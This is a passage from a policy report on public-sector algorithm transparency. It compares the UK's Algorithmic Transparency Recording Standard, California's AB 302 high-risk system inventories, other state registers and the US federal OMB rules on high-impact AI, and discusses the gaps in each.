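Each record covers one tool and has two tiers. Tier 1, which is for the general public, contains the tool's name, a few sentences on what it does and why the organisation uses it, and contact details. The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), gives the example of an invented council that uses an algorithm to assign secondary school places. A parent could learn from Tier 1 that the tool applies the published admissions criteria, and that the council introduced it partly because appeals had exposed mistakes in the manual process.

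Tier 2 is for journalists, campaigners and other public bodies. It identifies the team and the senior official responsible for the tool, describes any supplier's role, and gives more detail on the data and how the tool works. A new version of the template in May 2025 separated the data used to develop a tool from the data it processes in operation, and was easier to complete for off-the-shelf products and large language models.

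According to the guidance, most teams can write a record in three to five hours once they have the information. At five hours each, all 136 records would have taken one person less than five months. Filling in the form isn't a serious burden, though gathering the facts from suppliers and getting lawyers, press officers and senior managers to approve the text surely takes longer.

### Which tools and organisations the rules cover

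An organisation must publish a record of a tool if it interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect the public. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. They count a tool as influential even if it only sorts or scores cases for an official, and they apply to pilots as well as finished systems.

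As in Canada, whether the standard applies depends on how an organisation uses the software. A program that converts handwriting into text is out of scope in an archive but may be in scope if a department uses it on paper application forms, because it could disadvantage applicants with unusual handwriting. An official who summarises meetings with a general-purpose AI assistant doesn't need to publish a record, but a department must publish one if it uses a similar tool to summarise the public's responses to a consultation.

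Some of the exclusions are debatable, such as the one for software that departments use to clean up databases by identifying records that belong to the same person. The Dutch migration directorate's system, which failed its 2022 audit, did a similar job. A wrong match can cause trouble for someone long before an official makes a formal decision.

The policy defines an algorithmic tool as one that uses "complex algorithms", but this does not necessarily exclude a simple scheme like Robodebt. The guidance gives more weight to how a tool is used than to how complex it is, and public bodies have published records for mortgage calculators and for a program that works out care providers' fees from fixed rules.

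The duty applies to all government departments, and to the executive agencies and other public bodies that serve the public or regularly deal with it. The rollout began with 16 ministerial departments and the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs. Unlike the US order, it included the defence ministry. But the duty excludes organisations not covered by the Freedom of Information Act, including the intelligence agencies. The standard is only a recommendation for councils and other local bodies.

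### What organisations may withhold

The exemptions also come from freedom of information law. Officials are supposed to write a full record for internal use, then consider what they would release if someone requested it under that law. They publish that version, with any details they would have blacked out either removed or described more vaguely. The policy recommends giving a reason when they leave out a whole field. If they would have refused even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing.

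This design is sensible because officials already know the law, and one sensitive detail doesn't justify hiding a whole tool. The policy also tells departments to be careful with claims of commercial secrecy. Companies that sell algorithms for use on the public should expect this level of openness, and departments should say so before they bid.

The weak point is the tools with no record at all. The policy describes these cases as rare, but outsiders can't check that without a count. A department could publish the number of records it has withheld without naming the tools, except perhaps where the number itself would reveal sensitive information.

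### The voluntary years

In autumn 2023 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, surveyed 89 government bodies about AI, and 87 replied. Its report, *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), shows that 32 of the 87 were using AI, with 74 use cases in total. The auditors asked these 32 how often their AI complied with the transparency standard. Four said always, four usually, 11 sometimes, one rarely and 12 never.

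Eight bodies reported that they complied, but even that number seems too high. The following spring, the official repository had only six or seven records from the whole public sector, so at least one of the eight must have considered itself compliant without having a record there, perhaps because it thought none of its AI was in scope.

In the National Audit Office's survey, 21 of the 32 bodies used AI to support operational decisions, a category that included eligibility and enforcement. Some of those decisions may not have affected the public. If they all did, and each body had just one such tool, at least 14 tools lacked a record they should have had. The true number was probably higher, since the survey left out simple rule-based software, councils and police forces.

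Many organisations also lacked an overview of their own systems. Only 15 of the 32 said they always or usually identified AI use cases at an organisational level before deploying them. The auditors recommended that the government review compliance with the standard and consider whether it needed stronger enforcement.

New Zealand had already tried a different voluntary approach. Its Algorithm Charter, launched in July 2020, was a set of promises that agencies could sign, such as explaining their algorithms in plain English, managing bias and keeping human oversight. Each agency rated its own algorithms by the likelihood and severity of potential harm, and only had to apply the charter to those it rated high. More than 20 agencies signed. An independent review after the first year found broad support for the charter, but agencies wanted more help applying it and were unsure which algorithms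 it covered. The charter did not create a central register, so the public had no single place to look up the algorithms. Britain had a good template and a public repository, but the repository contained very little.

### How the number of records grew

The government announced the compulsory rule on 6 February 2024. In March it opened a new repository on its main website, GOV.UK, and began the rollout. Each department had to name one person to find all its in-scope tools and make sure someone wrote the records. This requirement responded directly to the lack of overview that auditors had found, which had also been a problem in New South Wales.

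Few records appeared for most of 2024. In November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, admitted to the Guardian that the public sector had not taken openness about its algorithms seriously enough. One reason for the delay was that the government did not publish its final rules on scope and exemptions until 17 December, more than ten months after the announcement. New records came out the same day.

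| Date | Published records | What had happened |
|---|---:|---|
| Spring 2024 | 6 or 7 | The rule was new and departments had only begun to list their tools |
| January 2025 | 33 | The scope rules were final and departments had published their first batches |
| May 2025 | 59 | More departments, agencies and councils had published |
| By July 2025 | More than 70 | A simpler template was in use |
| April 2026 | 125 | The deadline for departments' known tools had passed |
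| By August 2026 | 136 | More records had followed |

The Government Digital Service, which runs the standard, had published 59 records by May 2025 and had added 53 of them in the previous 12 months, according to its *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Its figures for recent months included 26 records from central government and ten from councils and devolved administrations. Councils had no duty to publish, so the new rule can't explain all of the growth. The council records included one for Camden's tool for identifying tenants who are falling behind on rent and one for a Sutton system that analyses sensor data. The Sutton record was among ten published on 28 January 2025, according to PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025).

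The last figure in the table comes from Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, for which a consultancy collected every published record. The 136 records came from 73 public bodies, on average fewer than two each. The technology department and the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most benefits, had the most, six each.

These numbers are small compared with the voluntary Dutch register, but most of that register's entries come from municipalities, and British councils have contributed few entries to the British one. The difference reflects how many organisations take part more than whether a legal or political duty works.

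### Parliament's complaint and the government's answer

In March 2025 the Committee of Public Accounts' *Use of AI in Government* criticised the slow progress. The committee, made up of MPs who examine public spending, had counted 33 records as of January and concluded that the delay was putting public trust at risk. It asked the technology department to report within six months on which departments were complying, but doubted whether the technology department had enough leverage over the rest of government.

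The government accepted the recommendations in June. It aimed to publish records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool that departments had identified as of March that year, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025). The target did not cover the agencies and other bodies attached to departments.

Departments need central approval for large digital projects, and the officials who review that spending now also check for compliance with the standard. A team must commit to publishing a record before it can get funding for an in-scope tool, as the minister Ian Murray explained in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). He also confirmed that the standard is government policy, not law.

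Withholding funding is a stronger threat than anything in the US inventory rules, but it has gaps. The check applies to spending that is above certain thresholds and that someone has flagged as AI. The standard also covers statistical models and other complex algorithms, so a team could build a tool that falls under the standard without triggering the check, if the tool is cheap or nobody calls it AI. A system that has been running for years may not need new approval. A team promises a record before it gets the money but completes it afterwards, so someone has to follow up to make sure it did.

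In December 2025 the government announced that it had met its target. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* overstates the result by calling it "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. The target covered only tools that departments had identified by March, nine months earlier, and it left out bodies such as the prison and probation service. It also came without the total number of tools on the departments' lists. A department that had overlooked half its tools could still have met the target by publishing records for the other half.

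Two months later Murray told Parliament that no single mandatory system counts all the AI tools in use across central government. Many of those tools would be outside the standard's scope. But without a wider list, nobody can check whether departments have excluded the right ones.

### What campaigners had already found

The best-known independent list is the Tracking Automated Government register, which the Public Law Project, a legal charity, launched in February 2023. It started with more than 40 tools, which the charity had found mainly through freedom of information requests and other public documents. More than a year later, the official repository had six or seven records. The two lists used different definitions, but the charity had clearly found far more tools than the government had persuaded departments to disclose.

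Some of the most contentious systems were missing from the repository in early 2024. The Home Office used an algorithm to help decide which couples to investigate for sham marriages. The Department for Work and Pensions used a machine learning model to look for possible fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. An advance is a loan that supports a claimant until the first payment, so wrongly delaying it can leave them without money for food or rent.

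The benefits model now has an official record. As of November 2026, it appears on the first page of the government's search site, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, along with tools that assess the risk of reoffending among people supervised by the prison and probation service. The standard was meant to reveal systems like these, and their records are the strongest evidence that making the standard compulsory was worthwhile, because departments had little reason to disclose them voluntarily.

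A record doesn't show whether a system is fair. In late 2024 the Public Law Project, a charity, used freedom of information law to obtain the benefits department's own analysis of the Universal Credit model. The analysis found that the model wrongly selected people from some groups more often than others, including by age and nationality. The department argued that a person always made the final decision. The standard requires organisations to describe their tools, but no outside auditor routinely tests whether the descriptions are accurate or the tools work as intended.

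The search site also makes dangerous systems hard to find. It lists the fraud model alongside two mortgage calculators and a chatbot that answers staff questions about recruitment, and the short descriptions don't show which tools could do the most harm. This will matter more as the repository grows.

In September 2026, the Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* called the government's adoption of AI opaque and unaccountable, and Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs backed the digital rights group's call for regulation. The same month, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people often don't know when AI is affecting them and their rights. Publishing more records will do little about that unless departments also tell people when a tool is used on them, because a claimant whose advance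 is late has no obvious reason to search a government website for a fraud model.

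## California reports no high-risk systems, then six, 2023 to 2026

California's inventory is required by law, whereas Britain's transparency standard is only a government policy. In October 2023 the state ordered its technology department to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use or plan to use. In the first year, agencies reported none. In June 2026 the department released a second inventory, which listed six systems in use, one of them for at least a decade.

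### What Assembly Bill 302 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 302 on 13 October 2023. The lower house had passed it 79–0, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 302 (Ward)* (2023) listed no known opposition. The committee expected the law to cover systems that decide who can get public benefits or predict whether someone will reoffend. Assemblymember Ward, the bill's author, cited fraud detection in unemployment claims as an example of the state's existing use of automated decision systems.

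The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023) defines a high-risk system in two stages. Software is an automated decision system if it meets four conditions:

1. It comes from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence.
2. It produces a simplified output, such as a score, a classification or a recommendation.
3. Someone uses it to assist or replace human discretion.
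4. It materially affects people.

The system is also high-risk if the decisions have "a legal or similarly significant effect". The law lists housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice as examples, so other kinds of decisions can count.

The word "assist" makes this definition broad. A score can count even if an official is free to ignore it, whereas under the federal test, the output must be a "principal basis" for the decision. The law is narrower about technology, excluding calculators, databases, spam filters and antivirus software. Like New York City's reporting law, it might therefore exclude a scheme such as Robodebt.

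For each system, the inventory must describe the decision, the benefits, the alternatives, any research on how well the system works, the personal data it uses, and the safeguards "if any". An agency with no safeguards can therefore comply by saying so. The law does not require anyone to test or fix a system. It sets no penalty for leaving a system out of the inventory and gives the technology department no new power to inspect agencies. The department reports to two legislative committees each year until the duty expires in January 2029.

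The law exempts the University of California, the Legislature, the courts and many state boards. CalMatters (2025), a non-profit news site, pointed out that cities, counties and school districts do not have to report either, though local governments often use AI in policing. The exemption for courts is becoming more important. Most of the state's roughly 60 courts have adopted policies on generative AI, and courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties are testing a tool that drafts orders, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI*.

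### The first inventory

The California Department of Technology emailed 204 state agencies and sent weekly reminders before the deadline of 30 August 2024. The form included the legal definition of a high-risk system. No agency reported having one, according to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). The department gives the number of replies as 197 in one place and 198 in others. It names six agencies that did not reply, which leaves 198.

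The 97% response rate does not show that agencies answered the form correctly. The corrections department reported no high-risk systems, although it was giving most prisoners a score for their risk of reoffending. The employment department also reported none, although it had used fraud scores to stop payments on more than a million unemployment claims.

Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that he knew only what agencies reported. He said his department might know that an agency had a contract for some software, but not whether or how the agency was using it. When reporters asked whether the corrections and employment systems qualified, he said it was up to the agencies to interpret the law.

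The report of no high-risk systems also seemed inconsistent with the Legislature's own cost estimates. When Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed in 2024 to require agencies to assess the risks of algorithms used in "consequential" decisions, legislative staff estimated that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Porat could not fully explain the contradiction but suggested that agencies might have been considering future systems that did not meet the inventory's definition. That is possible, but Assembly Bill 302 also covers proposed systems, so the inventory should have included any firm plans for high-risk ones.

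Victoria Copeland of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Stevie Glaberson of Georgetown Law asked for the department's underlying data. According to their 2026 CalMatters commentary, *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail*, they received a single spreadsheet with a column headed "Is ADS used" (ADS stands for automated decision system) and the word "no" beside every agency. They found no sign that the department had asked further questions. The spreadsheet also did not show whether an agency had considered a particular system and ruled it out, or had never looked.

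### The 2026 inventory

For the second inventory, the department surveyed 182 agencies and received 175 replies. It excused the other seven, in most cases because another agency had answered for them. The total fell from 204 mainly because California State University gave one reply this time instead of one for each campus. Four agencies reported eight systems, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*.

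| System | Agency | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Scores prisoners' needs and recommends rehabilitation programmes | In use |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Predicts whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release | In use |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Recommends responses to parole violations and whether to end someone's parole | In use |
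| Proctorio | California State University | Flags possible cheating in remote exams | In use |
| Turnitin AI detector | California State University | Estimates whether AI wrote a student's work | In use |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detector | Employment | Sorts unemployment claims by risk of fraud | In use |
| Cannabis Product Image Analyzer | Cannabis control | Checks whether packaging might attract children | In development |
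| Customised GPT | California State University | Identified job applicants who met the minimum qualifications | Abandoned in October 2025 |

The department put more work into checking the answers this time. When an agency reported a high-risk system, staff drew up follow-up questions based on four points:

- Are the automated features switched on and in use?
- Does the system materially affect people, in a legal or similarly significant way?
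- Which areas of life does it affect?
- Does it give a simple output that someone acts on immediately, or a more complex one that feeds into a wider review?

Staff then interviewed the agency to confirm its answers. The last question is odd, because the law covers any system that assists a decision, whether or not anyone acts on the output immediately. The question does not seem to have been decisive, though, since the employment department described its fraud detector as only one of many factors and the system still went on the list.

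A bigger weakness is that the department interviewed only agencies that had reported a system. Ten agencies originally reported one, and the other 165 replied that they had none. The interviews were therefore much better at removing systems from the list than at finding missing ones. Agencies could add a system after the deadline, but they had to volunteer it.

CalMatters reported that the department credited its more thorough evaluation for the increase. This does not explain why the corrections and employment departments changed their answers, since the interviews took place only after an agency had reported something. Press coverage probably helped, because CalMatters had named COMPAS and the unemployment fraud scores a year earlier, and both are now on the list. But its article had not mentioned Proctorio or Turnitin, so the university may have read the definition more carefully the second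 time.

### Seven systems that agencies withdrew

Six more agencies reported a total of seven systems, then decided that the definition did not cover them. The California Department of Technology published their reasons and agreed with all of them.

| Agency | System | Main reason for withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Traffic Mobility Insights | Informs general transport research, not decisions about individuals |
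| Department of Transportation | Vulnerable Roadside Users | Same reason |
| Institute for Regenerative Medicine | SentinelOne | A cybersecurity tool that does not materially affect people |
| California Science Center | Avigilon Control Center | The automated features are switched off |
| Department of Finance | Legislative Bill Analysis | Does not materially affect people or give a simplified output |
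| Department of Rehabilitation | Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling | Only compiles data, which the law excludes |
| Department of Health Care Access and Information | Funding Portal | Does not use AI, statistical modelling or data analytics to determine eligibility |

Most of these decisions look right. A tool for studying traffic does not decide anything about individual drivers, and the law was not meant to cover cybersecurity software.

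The last two are harder to judge. The rehabilitation department's system has "analytics and modeling" in its name, but the department described it as only a compilation of data. That may be accurate, but the department's short statement does not explain what staff do with the results. The excluded funding portal may have nothing to do with AI. Under the law's first condition, a system that applies fixed eligibility rules can refuse someone money without counting as an automated decision system.

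### How the law applies to three systems

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, uses a 74-question interview to score factors such as substance abuse, attitudes to crime and financial problems. A high score can trigger a referral to a treatment programme, and the scores also inform how closely the state supervises someone on parole. Staff can override the results, but the statistical score still helps them make discretionary decisions in criminal justice, an area the law explicitly names. The corrections department concluded in 2024 that the law did not cover COMPAS, which is difficult to reconcile with that wording.

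Legislators had good reason to want COMPAS on the list. The Senate committee's analysis of the bill cited a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS risk scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. It found that Black defendants were 77% more likely than others to get a high score for future violent crime. Courts there used the scores for different decisions, so the figure cannot be applied to California's prisons.

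The unemployment fraud detector is just as clear a case. The employment department told the California State Auditor that it had hired Thomson Reuters in December 2020 to check its data for signs of fraud, while criminal gangs were attacking pandemic benefits. Over the holidays that month, the department stopped payments on 1.1 million claims flagged as suspicious, without warning the claimants first. More than 600,000 of the claims, over half, turned out to be legitimate, but those claimants missed weeks of payments before they could unfreeze their accounts, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2022), which advises the Legislature on the budget. Some of the other claimants may also have been honest but never completed the process of unfreezing their accounts.

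Losing the money for rent and food is surely a significant effect, even though unemployment benefits are not among the law's six examples, which are not a complete list. Their absence might have given the employment department an excuse to leave the system out. However, the California Department of Technology's guidance for agencies, *Frequently Asked Questions*, lists software that recommends approving or denying benefits as its first example of a high-risk system.

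In 2025 the employment department would not tell CalMatters whether it still used the fraud algorithm, because it did not want to help criminals. A year later, the department named the supplier in its public entry and disclosed that the system compares claims with outside data, rates them as high, medium or low risk, and uses criminal records and the location of claimants' mobile devices. The department evidently could disclose the system's existence and purpose without giving away its detection rules. But the entry omits the 2020 freeze, any error rate, and whether payments stop while staff investigate.

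The third system is not on the list. Copeland and Glaberson say the state uses a model called Risk Segmentation, Stratification, and Tier to predict the "risk" of people on Medi-Cal, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and whether they are using too few services. A risk tier is a classification, and the law names health care. Whether the model is high-risk depends on who uses the tiers and for what. If staff use them to choose which patients to offer extra care, the law should cover the model. If officials only use them to plan budgets, it may be exempt for the same reason as the traffic research tools. The health care services department, which runs Medi-Cal, reported no high-risk systems. Agencies had to give reasons only when they withdrew a system, so the inventory includes no reason for this one's absence.

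Copeland and Glaberson also named a system that assesses disabled people's need for help at home. They say it has led to cuts in services.

### An entry for a score that the department cannot change

The California Static Risk Assessment scores a person from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk of violence) based on age, gender and criminal history. It predicts arrests rather than crimes, so it could have the same problem as the Dutch police forecasts if police watch some groups or neighbourhoods more closely than others.

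According to its entry in the inventory, a person who scores 5 cannot join the state's community re-entry programmes and gets "High Control" supervision on parole. The score also affects who gets priority for education and job training in prison. The parole tracking system uses the score when recommending how to respond to a violation and whether to end someone's parole.

According to the entry, the corrections department cannot change a score that the software calculated. Someone who disagrees with the score must appeal to the county that reported their criminal history to the state's justice department. The corrections department's own appeals process covers only scores that staff calculated by hand.

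This procedure could correct a record that includes someone else's conviction. But it would not help a man whose record accurately lists several serious convictions from his youth and who has behaved well for twenty years. The county would have nothing to correct, and the entry describes no other way to challenge an automated score. With COMPAS, a counsellor could lower his risk level, and the department's example of when to do so is a high score caused by a very old crime. The department calls the static score a "second opinion" on COMPAS, even though the static score is the one staff cannot adjust.

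The entry is much weaker on the scoring program's accuracy. The law calls for the results of any research, but the corrections department lists only the titles of three reports, including one by the State Auditor titled in part *Several Poor Administrative Practices Have Hindered Reductions in Recidivism*. The department notes that the University of California, Irvine, revalidated the program, but does not say how often the predictions were wrong or whether the errors differed by race. The only alternative it considers is having staff calculate the same score by hand.

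Some other entries are more candid. California State University acknowledges that outside studies have found false positives in AI detection, especially for students who are not native English speakers. It requires a person to review flagged work before anyone is disciplined. The cannabis department tested its packaging checker on hundreds of images and found "very comparable results" to its inspectors', but gives no figures.

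### Who decides, and the case against relying on disclosure

The California Department of Technology says California has a "federated governance model", in which each agency's chief information officer or equivalent decides what to report. Ward had said his bill would require the department to write guidelines for identifying high-risk systems. The department gives three useful examples in its guidance, but it tells agencies that need help interpreting the law to ask their own lawyers.

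The department could check agencies' answers without new powers. It already approves and oversees state technology projects, so it could compare the answers with the projects and contracts it knows about. Porat is right that a contract does not prove an agency is using a system, but contracts would at least show the department which agencies to question. The department could also interview a random sample of the agencies that reported nothing. If 20 interviews turned up five missing systems, legislators would have some idea of how much the inventory omits.

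Copeland and Glaberson think better reporting would not solve the main problem. They argue that with laws like this one, lawmakers concede from the start that agencies may use automated systems, then build an expensive bureaucracy around them, which makes the systems seem normal and makes them harder to remove. Disclosure also lets agencies describe their technology in flattering terms. Policymakers may then focus on the technology as described instead of asking whether to use it at all.

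The inventory gives some support to the point about flattering descriptions. The COMPAS entry lists many benefits, including less reliance on "gut feelings", but does not mention the reports of racial bias. The law encourages this omission because it requires entries to cover benefits and safeguards but not past harm.

The evidence that listing a system entrenches it is much weaker. California used COMPAS for about a decade before listing it, and state regulations already required the corrections department to use such a tool. The inventory did not make the system permanent, and removing the entry would not make it easier to abolish. Opponents of a system also need to know that it exists. Still, Copeland and Glaberson are right that this law gives nobody a way to stop a harmful system. A separate proposal, Senate Bill 1248, would have barred state employees from basing decisions solely on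 an automated system, but it failed in the appropriations process in May 2026.

CalMatters noted that the second inventory also leaves out Poppy, an AI assistant that helps state employees draft documents and research policy, and the version of ChatGPT that California State University buys from OpenAI. Neither is necessarily high-risk, but either could be if staff used it to recommend decisions about people. Newsom ordered a separate inventory of high-risk generative AI in 2023, but the technology department refused to give CalMatters a copy, calling its release an unnecessary security risk. CalMatters is compiling its own list of systems used by state and local agencies.

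### Inventories in other states

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 23-16* (2023) goes further than California's law. It covers every AI system that a state agency uses, whatever its risk, and requires the state's administrative services department to publish an inventory of these systems and keep assessing them for unlawful discrimination. One reason for the law was a child welfare tool that the state began using in 2016 and dropped three years later. Researchers at Yale University concluded that the agency had never understood how the tool worked, according to News From The States' *AI is used widely, but lawmakers have set few rules*.

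The published *AI Inventory* from the Connecticut Department of Administrative Services lists 28 systems and is supposed to show whether each one makes, informs or materially supports a decision. Only CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity tool, has a "yes". A program that looks for fraudulent claims has a "no", and so does one that scores students' written answers, although teachers can accept its scores. The list also shows that all 28 systems have had an impact assessment, including Grammarly and Microsoft Teams. It is hard to learn much from the impact assessment column because every answer is the same, as in California's column of "no" answers.

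New York State's first inventory listed 19 programs. Zou found that it left out the facial recognition that the motor vehicles department has used since 2010 to detect fraud. The head of the state's technology office admitted that the list was probably smaller than it should be.

Vermont has the broadest definition. The Vermont General Assembly's *Automated decision system; State procurement; inventory* requires the state to list any algorithm that uses data analysis to make or support a government decision, and to record whether an independent third party has tested it for bias. The first inventory listed 11 systems, such as tools for mapping road signs and monitoring computer networks, and none had been independently tested for bias. In *Report regarding Inventory of Artificial Intelligence Usage*, Nailor (2022) asked legislators to narrow the definition to AI because the existing one included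 spreadsheets, but they have kept the broad wording.

By January 2026 Vermont's list had grown to 26 entries, according to the Agency of Digital Services' *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Most are still for office software, maps and computer networks. One is for a rule-based program that scores tax returns for fraud and holds suspicious ones for later processing. California's definition might well exclude this program. Vermont rates the program's effect on residents as "indirect" and has not had it independently tested for bias.

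## How United States agencies decided which AI was high-impact, 2024 to 2026

A California agency only has to describe the systems it calls high-risk. Since 2024, US federal agencies have had to test AI in a similar category, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal, or else stop using it. Federal agencies still decide for themselves which uses belong in the category. In the 2025 inventory they included 445 of about 3,600 uses, and often left others out because they did not consider the AI's output a main basis for any decision.

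### Two rulebooks with the same key phrase

OMB, the White House office responsible for the inventories, issued both rulebooks. It issued the first, known as M-24-10 and titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2024 under President Joe Biden. In April 2025, under President Donald Trump, it replaced the first with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21).

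M-24-10 defined two overlapping categories of AI. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision about a particular person or organisation, and that decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on matters such as their civil liberties, employment or access to public services. AI was safety-impacting if it could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

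M-25-21 merges the two earlier categories into high-impact AI. The AI's output must still serve as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with significant effects, but the listed effects no longer include harm to the environment. This test appears in both memos, as Langevin points out in *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026), an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, though some accounts treat it as new in 2025.

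The bigger change is in how agencies apply the test. Under each memo, agencies should presume that AI belongs in the category if it is used for a listed purpose, such as medical diagnosis, policing, benefits or hiring.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both | High-impact |
| When AI for a listed purpose is presumed to count | When agencies use it to "control or significantly influence" the outcome | When it "serves as a principal basis" for the decision |
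| Who can rule it out | Only the agency's chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| When the chief AI officer must tell OMB | Within 30 days | On request |
| Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Under the 2024 memo, software that strongly influenced hiring was in the category by default, and the chief AI officer needed a documented reason to remove it. The 2025 presumption is close to circular, because an agency presumes that hiring software is high-impact if it is a principal basis for the decision, and whether it is one is what the agency has to work out. OMB adds in a footnote that AI can play a part in decisions in the listed areas without being high-impact.

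According to OMB, AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency cannot remove the label just because a person signs off on the result.

The list of purposes also became shorter and no longer includes protecting the integrity of elections, detecting emotions, catching students who cheat, choosing whom to audit or making recommendations about child custody. AI for these purposes can still meet the general definition, but agencies no longer have to presume that it does. Neither memo covers software that only follows rules written by people, so a scheme such as Robodebt would be exempt from both.

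### Compliance with the 2024 rules

Agencies complied with M-24-10 far better than with earlier rules. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study, checked what agencies had published by 20 October 2024. Each agency was supposed to publish either a plan for following the memo or a statement that it used no AI the memo covered. Of 35 large agencies, 30 (86%) had done so. Only five of 40 agencies (12%) had published the plans required under a 2019 order on AI leadership.

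The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the 2019 order concerned plans for regulating AI and the 86% includes only large agencies. Of all 266 agencies the researchers examined, 55 had published a plan or statement. Still, there was real improvement, since all 24 main departments and agencies published a plan, and the five that missed the September deadline were only a few weeks late.

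Of the 42 agencies that published full plans, 25 said they were developing rules for generative AI, but only nine explained how they were putting safeguards into practice. Many of the people in charge were also short of time and money. Wang and colleagues found that 89% of publicly named chief AI officers already held another senior post, such as chief information officer. About two thirds of agencies had not asked Congress for funding specifically for AI. Excluding the Department of Defense, those that had asked requested an average of $270,000 for the chief AI officer's staff and operations.

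Agencies did worse with the compliance plans required under M-25-21, which were due just before a 43-day government shutdown. According to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), reporters could not find plans from 11 of the 24 main agencies. The available plans show that agencies used different methods to decide which AI was high-impact. The Energy Department had a working group with a checklist, the Labor Department had an impact assessment form, and the Transportation Department consulted a committee on safety, rights and security.

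### Why the inventory grew by both 69% and 105%

The 2024 inventory has two totals because OMB first published it before every agency had reported. On 17 December 2024, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* contained 1,757 uses from 37 agencies, including 227 that were rights-impacting or safety-impacting. By 23 January 2025, OMB had added the departments of Justice, Transportation and Education and the credit union regulator. The inventory then contained 2,133 uses, including 351 in the two risk categories.

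All 124 of the additional risky uses came from the Justice Department, which reported late and raised the government-wide number by more than half. In *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025), the federal chief information officer reported that winter that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of their rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses, and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Those figures also leave out the Justice Department, because they cover only the first 37 agencies.

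The 2025 inventory listed 3,611 uses. The growth rate depends on which 2024 total it is compared with:

3,611 ÷ 2,133 = 1.69, a rise of 69%

3,611 ÷ 1,757 = 2.055, a rise of about 105%

The first figure appears in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by the Washington think tank Brookings, and the second in Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The 69% figure is better because it comes from comparing two nearly complete lists.

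But neither figure measures how much more AI the government was using. About 9% of the 2025 entries were for uses that agencies had retired. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the entries that gave a stage of development were pilots or were not yet deployed.

Most of the growth came from the five agencies with the longest lists:

| Agency | Uses in 2024 | Uses in 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 447 |
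| NASA | 18 | 425 |
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 367 |
| Energy | 79 | 340 |
| Justice | 240 | 314 |
| All others | 1,296 | 1,718 |
| **Total** | **2,133** | **3,611** |

NASA's list became more than 23 times as long, but its use of AI had not changed much. Jennifer Dooren, a NASA spokeswoman, said the agency was now including research and development projects it had not reported before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

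The reporting rules had changed in the meantime. Under OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), agencies left out research and development unless it already influenced decisions about people or had approval to enter regular operations. OMB's 2025 instructions also required agencies to list research aimed at building particular AI applications for their own use. NASA's totals had also varied widely before, starting with the 390 uses GAO counted for fiscal year 2022.

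Without NASA, the government's total rose by 51%, from 2,115 to 3,186. Some of that growth may also come from changes in reporting. The Energy Department's list more than quadrupled, and the department had attributed an earlier jump in 2023 to clearer rules about research. Valerie Wirtschafter, who carried out the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the overall increase probably came from both better reporting and new uses, as well as from NASA.

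### How agencies came to certify common tools in bulk

OMB's 2025 instructions also took many everyday tools out of the main list. The 2020 order had exempted AI in common commercial products, but the 2024 instructions required agencies to list each use separately, even if it relied entirely on an off-the-shelf product, and to say whether it did.

By 2025, AI was built into so much office software that OMB considered it "impracticable" for agencies to report every instance. But agencies could not omit these tools, because Congress had required the inventory by law. OMB therefore listed 20 common uses that agencies could certify together on one form. These uses include drafting documents, summarising long reports, sorting email, writing code and unlocking a phone with facial recognition. If 30 offices in an agency use AI to draft letters, the agency can report it once. It must publish its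 list of common uses as well as its main list. The Federal Reserve Board's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) has separate lists of "individual" and "consolidated" uses for 2025, but only individual uses for 2024.

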